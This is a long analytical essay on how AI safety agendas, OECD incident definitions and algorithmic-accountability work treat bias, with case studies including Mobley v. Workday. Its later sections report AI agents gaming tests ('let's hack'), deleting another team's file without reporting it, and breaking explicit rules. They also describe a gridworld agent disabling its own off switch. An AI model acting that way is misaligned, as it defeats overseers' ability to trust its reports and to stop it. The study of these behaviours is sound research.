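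Supporters of the 2016 definition can fairly reply that defining accidents as unintended does not imply that all harm is unintended. *Concrete Problems* listed abuse and fairness as separate subjects and asked for more work on both. But the reply fails when "AI safety" comes to mean only the prevention of accidents, and the paper encouraged that usage a little by remarking that people often called work on accidents "AI safety" in public discussions.

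Critics who describe every unequal result as a choice by the powerful, on the other hand, may miss errors that are easy to correct. When researchers showed their numbers to the manufacturer of the healthcare program, the company confirmed the bias and helped them look for a better objective. Accusing the company of bad faith would have been unfair given the evidence, and might have made it less willing to share its data.

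### The OECD's definition of an incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, avoided the problem of intention by defining a different word. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

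- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Officials and outside experts worked on the definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Under these definitions, an incident can be intentional, and the system does not have to be badly designed. Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes deliberate misuse.

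Three of the four cases clearly qualify. The healthcare program harmed the health of a group of people, and the Dutch model broke laws that protect fundamental rights. Google Photos qualifies because the definition covers psychological harm and intangible harms such as damage to a person's reputation. The fourth case, the Nest camera that failed in testing, was a near miss, which counts as an *AI hazard*, an event that could plausibly have led to an incident.

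The OECD's reporting form includes an answer that closely matches the Dutch case. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) ask people submitting reports to say how the system was involved. One possible answer is that it malfunctioned. Another, which the 2016 definition does not cover, is that the system "functions as intended but fails to comply with existing legal frameworks".

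COMPAS remains difficult to classify. A defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong score has clearly suffered. But ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether a higher rate of such errors among black defendants violates anyone's rights. Under the OECD's definition, legislators and courts decide that question, which is probably as it should be. The drawback is that discrimination may not be counted where the law permits it, unless someone can show one of the other kinds of harm.

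A broad definition also doesn't help if nobody notices the event. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has relied on news reports, though the organisation plans to let the public submit cases. Alciné could see the label on his own photographs, and the story was in the news within days. A patient whom the healthcare program ranked too low saw no sign of it, and researchers needed access to both the scores and the medical records to find the pattern. Lists of incidents are therefore likely to undercount discrimination relative to crashes and offensive outputs, even when the definition treats them alike.

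### Should AI safety cover all harm from AI?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the widest proposal. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Work on biased hiring software would then be safety research in the same sense as work on superintelligence, whether or not the bias counts as an accident.

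Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that many researchers already accept something like this in principle, and they cite the definition in *Concrete Problems* as an example. It is a poor example, because that definition covers only unintended harm from poor design, and the paper sets fairness aside in the same introduction. It better supports their other claim, that safety researchers tend to work with a narrower idea than the one they profess.

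They argue in part that different harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in its training data. A field that studied only one of these outputs would miss the connection. The healthcare algorithm supports this argument, since its fault was a textbook case of a badly chosen objective. The Dutch model supports it less, because that case has more to do with law and administration than with the behavior of learning agents.

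Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue on practical grounds that where people draw the boundary of a field affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. They imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent and another that considers only catastrophes, and conclude that the first would prevent more harm. They also warn that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harm their products already do.

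Critics may worry that this would take attention away from catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority. If preventing a catastrophe is the best way to reduce harm, a community that ranks projects on their merits will put it first. They suspect it is not the best way, but their argument does not depend on that.

The reply is sound, but it compares a community that ranks projects correctly with one that doesn't, and the first will do better by definition. Researchers can't measure how much harm a project will prevent, especially when the harm has never happened. A broad field might drift towards problems with good data, such as error rates in existing software, and neglect those that are harder to study, while a narrow field might do the opposite. Amodei had defended specialisation on the grounds that people do better research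 when they concentrate on one thing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want shared conferences and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in AI companies. They give plausible reasons to expect benefits from this, but no example of a company or field that tried it and prevented more harm.

Even their definition does not cover everything the accountability documents asked for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions of power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They say the same of explanations that people may be owed for their own sake, and of justice for people a system has already harmed. In the COMPAS case, researchers can work out how many people each version of the program would wrongly flag, but it is a question of legitimacy who has the authority to choose between the versions. A court could also cause less harm overall while still keeping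 its formula secret from defendants.

The Dutch parents needed the tax authority to stop using nationality, but they also needed to see their files, get their money back and hear officials admit what had happened. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account, only the first of these needs is a matter for safety research. They allow a project to belong to more than one field, so an audit of the model could count as safety work when it helps prevent further wrongful checks, and as work on justice when it helps establish what the state owes the families.

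## Automated decision systems or intelligent agents: what each agenda pictured

The Dutch benefits model gave each application a score, and officials handled every step after that. People who wrote about AI safety mostly pictured instead a machine that acts on its own, often taking many actions in pursuit of a goal. This difference affected which harms each group of authors noticed, whom they held responsible and how they proposed to test a system.

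### How the authors defined the machine

Russell and colleagues begin the priorities paper by writing that AI research had focused for about 20 years on building agents, systems that "perceive and act in some environment". The open letter begins the same way. Their standard form for a safety proof is a theorem about "an agent design", and they describe agents made of separate modules for predicting the world, scoring outcomes and choosing actions. They mention systems that fit this model badly, such as theorem provers and powerful prediction systems, only briefly in the long-term part of the paper.

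Amodei and colleagues discuss ordinary classifiers as well as learning agents. However, they expected accidents to matter more because of three trends, all of which lead towards agents:

- *Reinforcement learning* ties a system closely to its environment, because its actions change the situation it then learns from.
- *More complex agents and environments* create more opportunities for harm. A complex environment contains more things to break, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. Amodei and colleagues suggest this may be why researchers had studied these problems so little.
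- *Autonomy* removes the person who might catch a mistake. Systems that only make recommendations, such as speech recognisers, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct.

They add that safety problems can exist without any of these trends, which they call possible amplifiers.

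Two other safety agendas were entirely about agents. In MIRI's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which the priorities paper cites, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to make an agent far more intelligent than people reliably pursue its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind took up the more immediate question of how to build agents that act as their users intend. They proposed training a model on a user's feedback about an agent's behaviour to predict what the user wants, and training the agent on those predictions.

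The FAT/ML principles start with automated decision-making algorithms in pricing, employment and criminal sentencing. Russell's group focused on how an agent should make good decisions, while the FAT/ML group focused on the people affected by decisions, who may want to challenge them. USACM defined an algorithm more broadly, as a self-contained, step-by-step set of operations that a computer performs, but its principles also concern decisions.

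AI Now changed its definition of AI between its two reports. In 2016 Crawford and her co-authors borrowed the rational agent, a system that acts to get the best expected outcome, from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Since Russell also co-wrote the priorities paper, the two groups started from nearly the same concept. That concept suited AI Now's report badly, because much of the software it covers, such as diagnostic tools, gives people advice rather than acting on its own. Campolo and colleagues cite the same textbook in 2017, but only to note that the field never settled on a clear definition. They use "AI" for a "broad assemblage of technologies", from early rule-based programs to deep neural networks.

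Lawmakers had a practical reason to define systems by their use, since officials and courts must be able to tell whether a rule applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force on the city's own software, covered programs that agencies use to "make or assist in making decisions".

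Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it would not cover a case in which an official reads a score and then decides, though Local Law 49 would. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

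AI Now's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) went further than either law. It proposed that public agencies publish an assessment of each automated decision system before buying it. Each agency would also publish its own definition of such a system. Reisman and colleagues wanted "system" to include the training data and the people and institutions around the software, so that assessments would cover them too.

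Two simple machines show how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | A fixed formula that scores benefit claims for an official | A robot that cleans an office |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Not an agent in the usual sense | Covered |
| Amodei and colleagues | Not covered, since it does not learn | Covered, if it learns |
| MIRI's 2014 agenda | Not covered | Not covered, unless it is far more intelligent than people |
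| DeepMind's 2018 agenda | Not covered | Covered, if it learns from reward |
| FAT/ML principles | Covered | Hardly covered, since it makes no decisions about people |
| Campolo and colleagues | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered only if the official adds little or nothing | Not covered |
| Local Law 49 | Covered, if a city agency uses it | Not covered |

### One bad action or a pattern over many people

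When a robot breaks a vase, anyone in the room can see the damage and probably what caused it. The harm from a biased hiring program may be much harder to notice, because each rejection can look reasonable and the harm appears only when someone compares hundreds of them.

The two kinds of harm need different tests. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who watches 100 ordinary tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An average success rate of 99.99% would hide the problem. It makes more sense to put the agent in situations likely to provoke the failure. Amodei and colleagues propose something like this for side effects, using a simulated room full of vases that are rearranged for each trial.

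A discriminatory program does less harm each time, but does it much more often. The tester has to run it on many ordinary cases and compare results across groups. These checks have to continue after release, as Campolo and colleagues recommended, since a program may treat people fairly in one town and not in another.

The two pictures also suggest holding different people responsible. Amodei's group writes about a designer who chose the wrong objective, and Leike's about a user whose intentions the agent should follow, so the wishes that define success belong to someone the machine works for. The accountability documents are mostly about the people affected by decisions, such as job applicants and defendants, and the institution that owes them an answer. An agent could follow an employer's intentions perfectly and still treat applicants unfairly.

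### A job site seen both ways

A recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, can be described as both an automated decision system and an intelligent agent. Campolo and colleagues mention predictions of "our taste in music" in the same sentence as predictions of crime and fitness for a job. The closest example in *Concrete Problems* is a program that displays popular adverts in ever larger type. Amodei and colleagues write that a company can catch or replace an obviously faulty program of this kind, "leading only to a temporary loss of revenue". This assessment includes the company's loss but leaves out the effects on people who see the wrong adverts.

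A job site that recommends vacancies and earns money from clicks might show a well-paid management job to 60 of every 1,000 qualified men and 30 of every 1,000 equally qualified women. A woman who isn't shown the job can't tell from her own screen that anything is wrong, since 940 of every 1,000 men don't see it either. An auditor could find the difference by comparing what the site shows to matching male and female profiles. In this view, the site is an automated decision system, and the harm is the gap between how often it shows the job to men and to women.

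Viewed as an agent, the site perceives clicks and acts by choosing what to show next. Its designers could reward it for clicks today or for clicks over a month.

| What the site shows | Clicks per day | How long the user stays | Clicks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that suit her | 5 | 10 days, until she finds work | 50 |
| Jobs that suit her less well | 3 | 30 days | 90 |

A site rewarded for today's clicks will show a job seeker suitable jobs, because she clicks on 5 of those and only 3 worse ones. If its reward is the monthly total, it will learn to show her worse jobs and keep her unemployed. Nobody intended this, and comparing men with women would not reveal it if the site treats both equally badly. Russell and colleagues describe a related effect, *stabilization*, in which an agent's actions gradually make its environment "better fitted to the agent". The site's audience comes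 to consist of people who keep clicking because they haven't found work.

The agent picture also suggests remedies. The designers could reward the site when users find jobs, if they can collect that information. Amodei and colleagues mention a more general idea, *variable indifference*, which would let an agent pursue its reward without trying to influence certain things, such as human behaviour. They do not explain how to build it, and a recommender is mostly meant to influence what people do.

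Their remark about recommendations therefore seems too reassuring. It holds reasonably well for speech recognisers, because a user can usually see a wrong word and correct it. But a job seeker can't correct for vacancies she never sees. A small loss to each of ten million users also adds up to a great deal of harm.

### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to join the two pictures. It appeared at FAccT, the conference that grew out of the FAT/ML workshops, and one of its co-authors, David Krueger, had also worked on DeepMind's 2018 agenda. Chan and colleagues avoid dividing systems into agents and everything else. They identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

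- *Underspecification*: the designers give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it. The job site's designers ask for clicks and leave the method to the program.
- *Directness of impact*: the system affects the world without a person in between. The site's choices go straight to the user's screen.
- *Goal-directedness*: the system behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
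- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another over time. The site that maximises monthly clicks does this, while the one that maximises today's clicks does not.

Chan and colleagues expect systems with more agency to cause more harm that builds up slowly or spreads through society, often affecting people the designers never considered. They also insist that recognising agency in a system does not reduce human responsibility for it. This answers a reasonable worry among accountability researchers that calling software an "agent" would revive the excuse "the algorithm did it".

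Treating agency as a matter of degree describes recommenders well, but it is hard to use in law, where a rule either applies to a system or does not. The scale also does not measure danger. The Dutch model would score low on most of the four characteristics because its scores affected parents only through officials, yet it contributed to one of the worst cases of algorithmic harm on record.

### Agents that spend money or choose applicants

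By 2025 companies were selling language model agents, which can browse websites, send messages and pay for things as well as generate text. Suppose a user asks one to buy a return ticket to Madrid for less than $300. If it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, she can see the mistake, which is the kind of accident "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes. If it buys a suitable ticket for $280 when the same seat was available for $270, she will probably never know. A million such purchases would cost users an extra $10 million.

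There is some evidence that agents make mistakes of this less visible kind. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research built a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other agents. All the models it tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times more advantage from responding quickly than from offering better quality. Each purchase might look sensible on its own, so finding this bias requires comparing many cases, as auditors do to find discrimination.

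An agent that screens job applicants can cause both kinds of harm at once. An employer might tell one to fill 20 interview slots by Friday. The agent scores the applications, writes to the best candidates and books them. It finds that candidates who ask for a sign-language interpreter take two days longer to book, so it skips them and moves on to the next person on the list. Amodei and colleagues would call this a side effect, but it also discriminates against disabled people.

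An audit of the scores alone would find nothing, since the agent scored everyone fairly. Someone who read its log might see only a series of efficient bookings. An auditor could find the problem only by following candidates through the whole process and comparing how many in each group got an interview. Even that could fail if the auditor combined too many different jobs. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in the aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

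### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit on these questions concerns much less agentic software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says that all rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

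Workday argued that the federal laws against discrimination in hiring did not cover it because it only sold software. These laws also apply to an employer's "agent", which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed with Workday, holding that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate the work of rejecting candidates to its tools.

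Her test depends on which function the employer handed over, not on how the software works. She found nothing in the law that distinguishes "an automated agent versus a live human one". By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be liable, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin also described what could happen without this rule. A vendor could knowingly sell a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically black college to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor were not covered either, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

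She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because even awareness of unequal effects does not prove intent. The surviving claims are for *disparate impact*, in which an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A court can find disparate impact without deciding what the designer had in mind, the question that makes discrimination hard to classify under the 2016 definition of an accident.

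The next dispute was over whether a recommendation counts as taking part in a decision. Workday said that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success. But one of its tools compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically. She allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim because he had plausibly alleged a single policy that affected them all.

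Her reasoning resembles the SCHUFA judgment. It differs sharply from the view of recommendations in *Concrete Problems* and is more realistic about hiring. The plaintiffs cite testimony that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting platform and made more than 27 million job offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about 13 applications for each offer. A recruiter with too many applications to read may well start with those marked "strong" and never reach the rest.

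The same figures show why one person's rejections can't prove discrimination. If every application had an independent chance of success of about 7.6%, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. Among a million such people, that would be a few hundred, even without discrimination. This is only a rough guide, because real chances vary greatly between people and jobs. Lin accepted Mobley's rejections as enough for a plausible claim, which was all Mobley needed at that stage, but proving disparate impact requires data on many applicants.

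In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let the plaintiffs argue that Workday's software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. According to Sellers, Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". The two claims are compatible in one sense, since an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications and still be a proxy for illness.

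In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. On this view, the case concerns thousands of separate hiring decisions rather than a single system that could be tested.

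That is a serious argument if it is accurate, because software that never scored an application can't have discriminated against the applicant. Only 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on any of the disputed features, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The company points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and employers that did not. But people who sue over rejection will mostly have rejections to report, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each employer before and after it switched a feature on.

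Nobody, including the plaintiffs' expert, has been able to run that test for age, because the data that Workday and others handed over does not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually, with little more than their own rejections as evidence.

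## What AI safety agendas kept and dropped after 2016

In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors left fairness, privacy, security and abuse to other researchers, and they avoided scenarios about superintelligence. Safety researchers have since taken up security and abuse, and they now usually call the latter misuse. The loss of human control over AI has also become one of their main subjects. They still mostly leave out fairness and privacy, though for a different reason.

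*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into small puzzles for learning agents. Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped revise and extend it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), concerns AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

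The fourth is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an April meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark helped plan it, and part of it follows the scheme of their priorities paper from ten years earlier, including the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

| Agenda | Fairness | Privacy | Misuse | Loss of control |
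|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Out, by name | Out, by name | Out, by name | Mostly out, though it studies related faults in weaker agents |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Not among the eight problems | Not among the eight problems | Not among the eight problems | In |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Out, by name, except as a value for models to learn | Out, by name | In | In |
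| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Given as an example of misalignment, but not severe enough to cover | No section of its own | In | In |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Not a topic | One of many effects to measure | In | In |

### Loss of control

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind gave each gridworld puzzle two scores. The first is the agent's reward, which it sees and learns to increase. The second is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers really want. When the two differ, the puzzle represents a case in which a designer has left something out of the objective.

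In the off-switch puzzle, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. One square on the direct route stops the agent half the time, and a stopped agent keeps losing points until the run ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the switch by stepping on a button, but that makes the route longer, for example 13 steps instead of 7.

| Route | Reward if the agent reaches the goal | Reward if the switch stops it | Average reward |
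|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50 − 7 = 43 | −100 | −28.5 |
| Past the button | 50 − 13 = 37 | Cannot happen | 37 |

The agent gets more visible reward by disabling its own off switch. The hidden score counts only runs without an interruption, so the direct route, which leaves the switch alone, scores higher, at 43 to 37. Leike and colleagues tested two learning agents on puzzles of this kind. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had any way to infer what the reward left out.

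Four of the eight puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds* cover problems from the 2016 list in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Scalable oversight is missing because it was harder to turn into a gridworld. The new puzzles include the off switch and an agent that can modify itself, and all eight were chosen with "very powerful artificial agents" in mind. Published 17 months after *Concrete Problems*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* used the same method, small experiments on weak agents, to study some of the worries that the earlier paper was meant to avoid.

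By 2025 these worries were near the centre of the field. Shah and colleagues are "most concerned about" a powerful system that pursues a long-term goal it knows its developers don't share, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. The *Singapore Consensus* treats loss of control as a separate research area, while noting that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

### Misuse and security

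The 2016 paper's definition of an accident excluded abuse because the user intends the harm. Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, contributed to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that report in recommending research on how to detect new kinds of misuse.

Language models had begun to write code by then, and Hendrycks and colleagues worried that hacking, which took specialised skill, would become much easier if someone trained a model for it. They wanted more researchers to use machine learning for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws.

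A model that can discuss almost any subject might be more useful to a terrorist than a cleaning robot, and its developer knows very little about most of the people who use it. Shah and colleagues argue that AI could give its users weapons expertise and "a large workforce," though they note that most publicly known misuse so far has involved manipulating information, such as deepfakes of politicians or impersonation in scam calls. One way to measure the danger is an *uplift study*, which compares how well people perform a task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without the model's help.

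Misuse is also hard to separate from the problems that Amodei's group chose to study. A system that reliably does what people want will also do what a malicious person wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think a technique could in principle avoid this trade-off, but they consider good governance essential. An agenda that covered only accidents could therefore achieve its goals and still leave people in more danger.

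The agenda has continued to widen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting in May 2026, reports a steep rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. Its contributors concluded that prevention was not enough, and they made research on helping society withstand misuse and failures, a short subsection in 2025, one of the agenda's four main areas. They also included child safety and mental health, with research on models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. These are mostly harms to individuals that are already happening, so safety researchers evidently do not restrict themselves to catastrophes. This makes it harder to explain the place of fairness in the agenda by severity alone.

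### Fairness and privacy

In 2021 *Unsolved Problems* repeated the 2016 exclusion of fairness almost word for word. Hendrycks and colleagues left out policy, privacy, fairness and ethics "for purposes of scope", but wrote that they "strongly support research on these related areas". Security was no longer on the list because the agenda now had a section on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues did include fairness in their 2021 paper, as one of the values that a model should learn, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. A researcher could make progress on teaching a model these values without checking how a lender's software treats women. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 agenda defined safety more widely than the 2016 paper had, by adding monitoring and the context in which people use a system. But the examples of context that Hendrycks and colleagues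 developed were cybersecurity and better decisions by political and military leaders.

Shah and colleagues came closer to including discrimination. They sort the risks of AI into four overlapping areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's wishes.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
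- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Their first example of misalignment is decision software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. "Knowingly" is used very broadly here, to cover any cause of the harm in the model or its training, including an "instinctive" bias, as long as the designers would not endorse it. The healthcare program would probably qualify, because its designers trained it to predict the wrong thing. The Dutch benefits model might not, because officials chose to use nationality.

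The plan does not address biased lending, because it covers only "severe harm", meaning harm consequential enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues add that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Their example is a self-driving car crash, which doesn't count because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

Google DeepMind's plan also leaves out mistakes, on the view that ordinary safety engineering can mostly keep them from becoming severe. An agent makes a mistake, for example, if it burns out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. The plan therefore excludes some of what Amodei's group would have called accidents, but it covers misuse. The main test has changed from whether anyone intended the harm, as it was in 2016, to how large the harm could be, and biased lending fails the new test because it is common.

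For most risks, a developer can release a product gradually, watch for problems and fix them, which Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate". That approach does not work for catastrophes, so the severity test is sensible. But "observe and mitigate" depends on someone observing the problem, and bias like the healthcare program's is hard to see from outside. A routine harm can also be very large when added up over millions of people. Shah and colleagues say other risks matter too, but their plan gives no method for finding this kind of bias.

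Their plan has no section on privacy. The closest topic is mass surveillance, which they list as a structural risk but set aside because such problems need new institutions as much as new techniques.

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* lists inequality and privacy among the effects that researchers should measure in field tests, along with effects on jobs, education and mental health. The contributors come closest to fairness when they discuss what a system should do if people disagree about how it should behave, and suggest learning from voting. They limited themselves to technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, which would exclude a program that only scores loans. This scope only partly explains the omission of fairness, because an employer can also ask a general-purpose model to rank job applicants.

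### Reward hacking in current models

In 2016 Olah called reward hacking and the other four problems "minor issues today". Shah and colleagues, who use the term *specification gaming*, now describe reward hacking as "a very common phenomenon". Developers train chatbots, for example, partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers they agree with. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time.

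Programming agents cheat more openly. The *Singapore Consensus* describes one that found weaknesses in how its work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Researchers have also reused the 2017 puzzles to study language model agents. In one puzzle in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent is supposed to water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. This is essentially the same problem as the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

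In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide range suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating, though even the best model still cheated occasionally.

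Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than the 2016 idea of reward hacking because it also includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In a case Faisal describes, an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a side effect, since the agent did free up the space but, like the robot that breaks the vase, damaged something the instruction didn't mention.

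The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied a more blatant kind of cheating in 2026. It counted cases in which a model went beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test or did something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model searched the records of each test for violations. Because it may have missed some, the institute treats its figures as minimum estimates.

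The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong in less than half of cases. The Decoder reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

The robot in *Concrete Problems* misbehaves because its designer forgot to rule something out. These models were given the rule and broke it, so more complete instructions would not have been enough. The institute also warned that the damage could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

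Gray Swan classifies reward hacking as "loss of control". This is only a label, but it fits Amodei's view in 2016 that the faults of a cleaning robot and those of the superintelligent machines Bostrom described were largely the same subject.

### Bias in the International AI Safety Reports

An international evidence review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments, initially gave bias a clearer place than most of the research agendas did. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), named biased outputs, deepfakes and scams as harms that general-purpose AI was already causing. The report treated bias as a safety problem without requiring proof that it was accidental or severe.

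The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025 and had a section on bias. Its summary mentions methods for reducing bias first among the existing technical ways to address risk. But neither version included bias among the "worst outcomes", which were large-scale unemployment, terrorism and the loss of human control.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower scope and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI. Bias fits that heading less well, because researchers had been documenting it in decision software for at least a decade. New models may discriminate in new ways, but a report on emerging risks will naturally give more space to dangers that have only just become possible. The change brought the review closer to the research agendas, with which it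 shares some contributors. Russell and Dietterich, the first two signatories of the 2015 open letter, are both among the report's authors.

### Why the UK's AI Safety Institute changed its name

The British government excluded bias much more explicitly. Rishi Sunak, prime minister when the AI Safety Institute began in 2023, said it would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

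In a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought it matched public expectations of such a body. In a written statement on the UK Parliament website, he said that the staff's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which was a matter for his department.

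Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that its focus "from the start has been on security". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also worked on social questions, including whether AI could manipulate public opinion. The institute may well have spent most of its time on security all along, but its stated purpose had included bias until the government expressly removed it.

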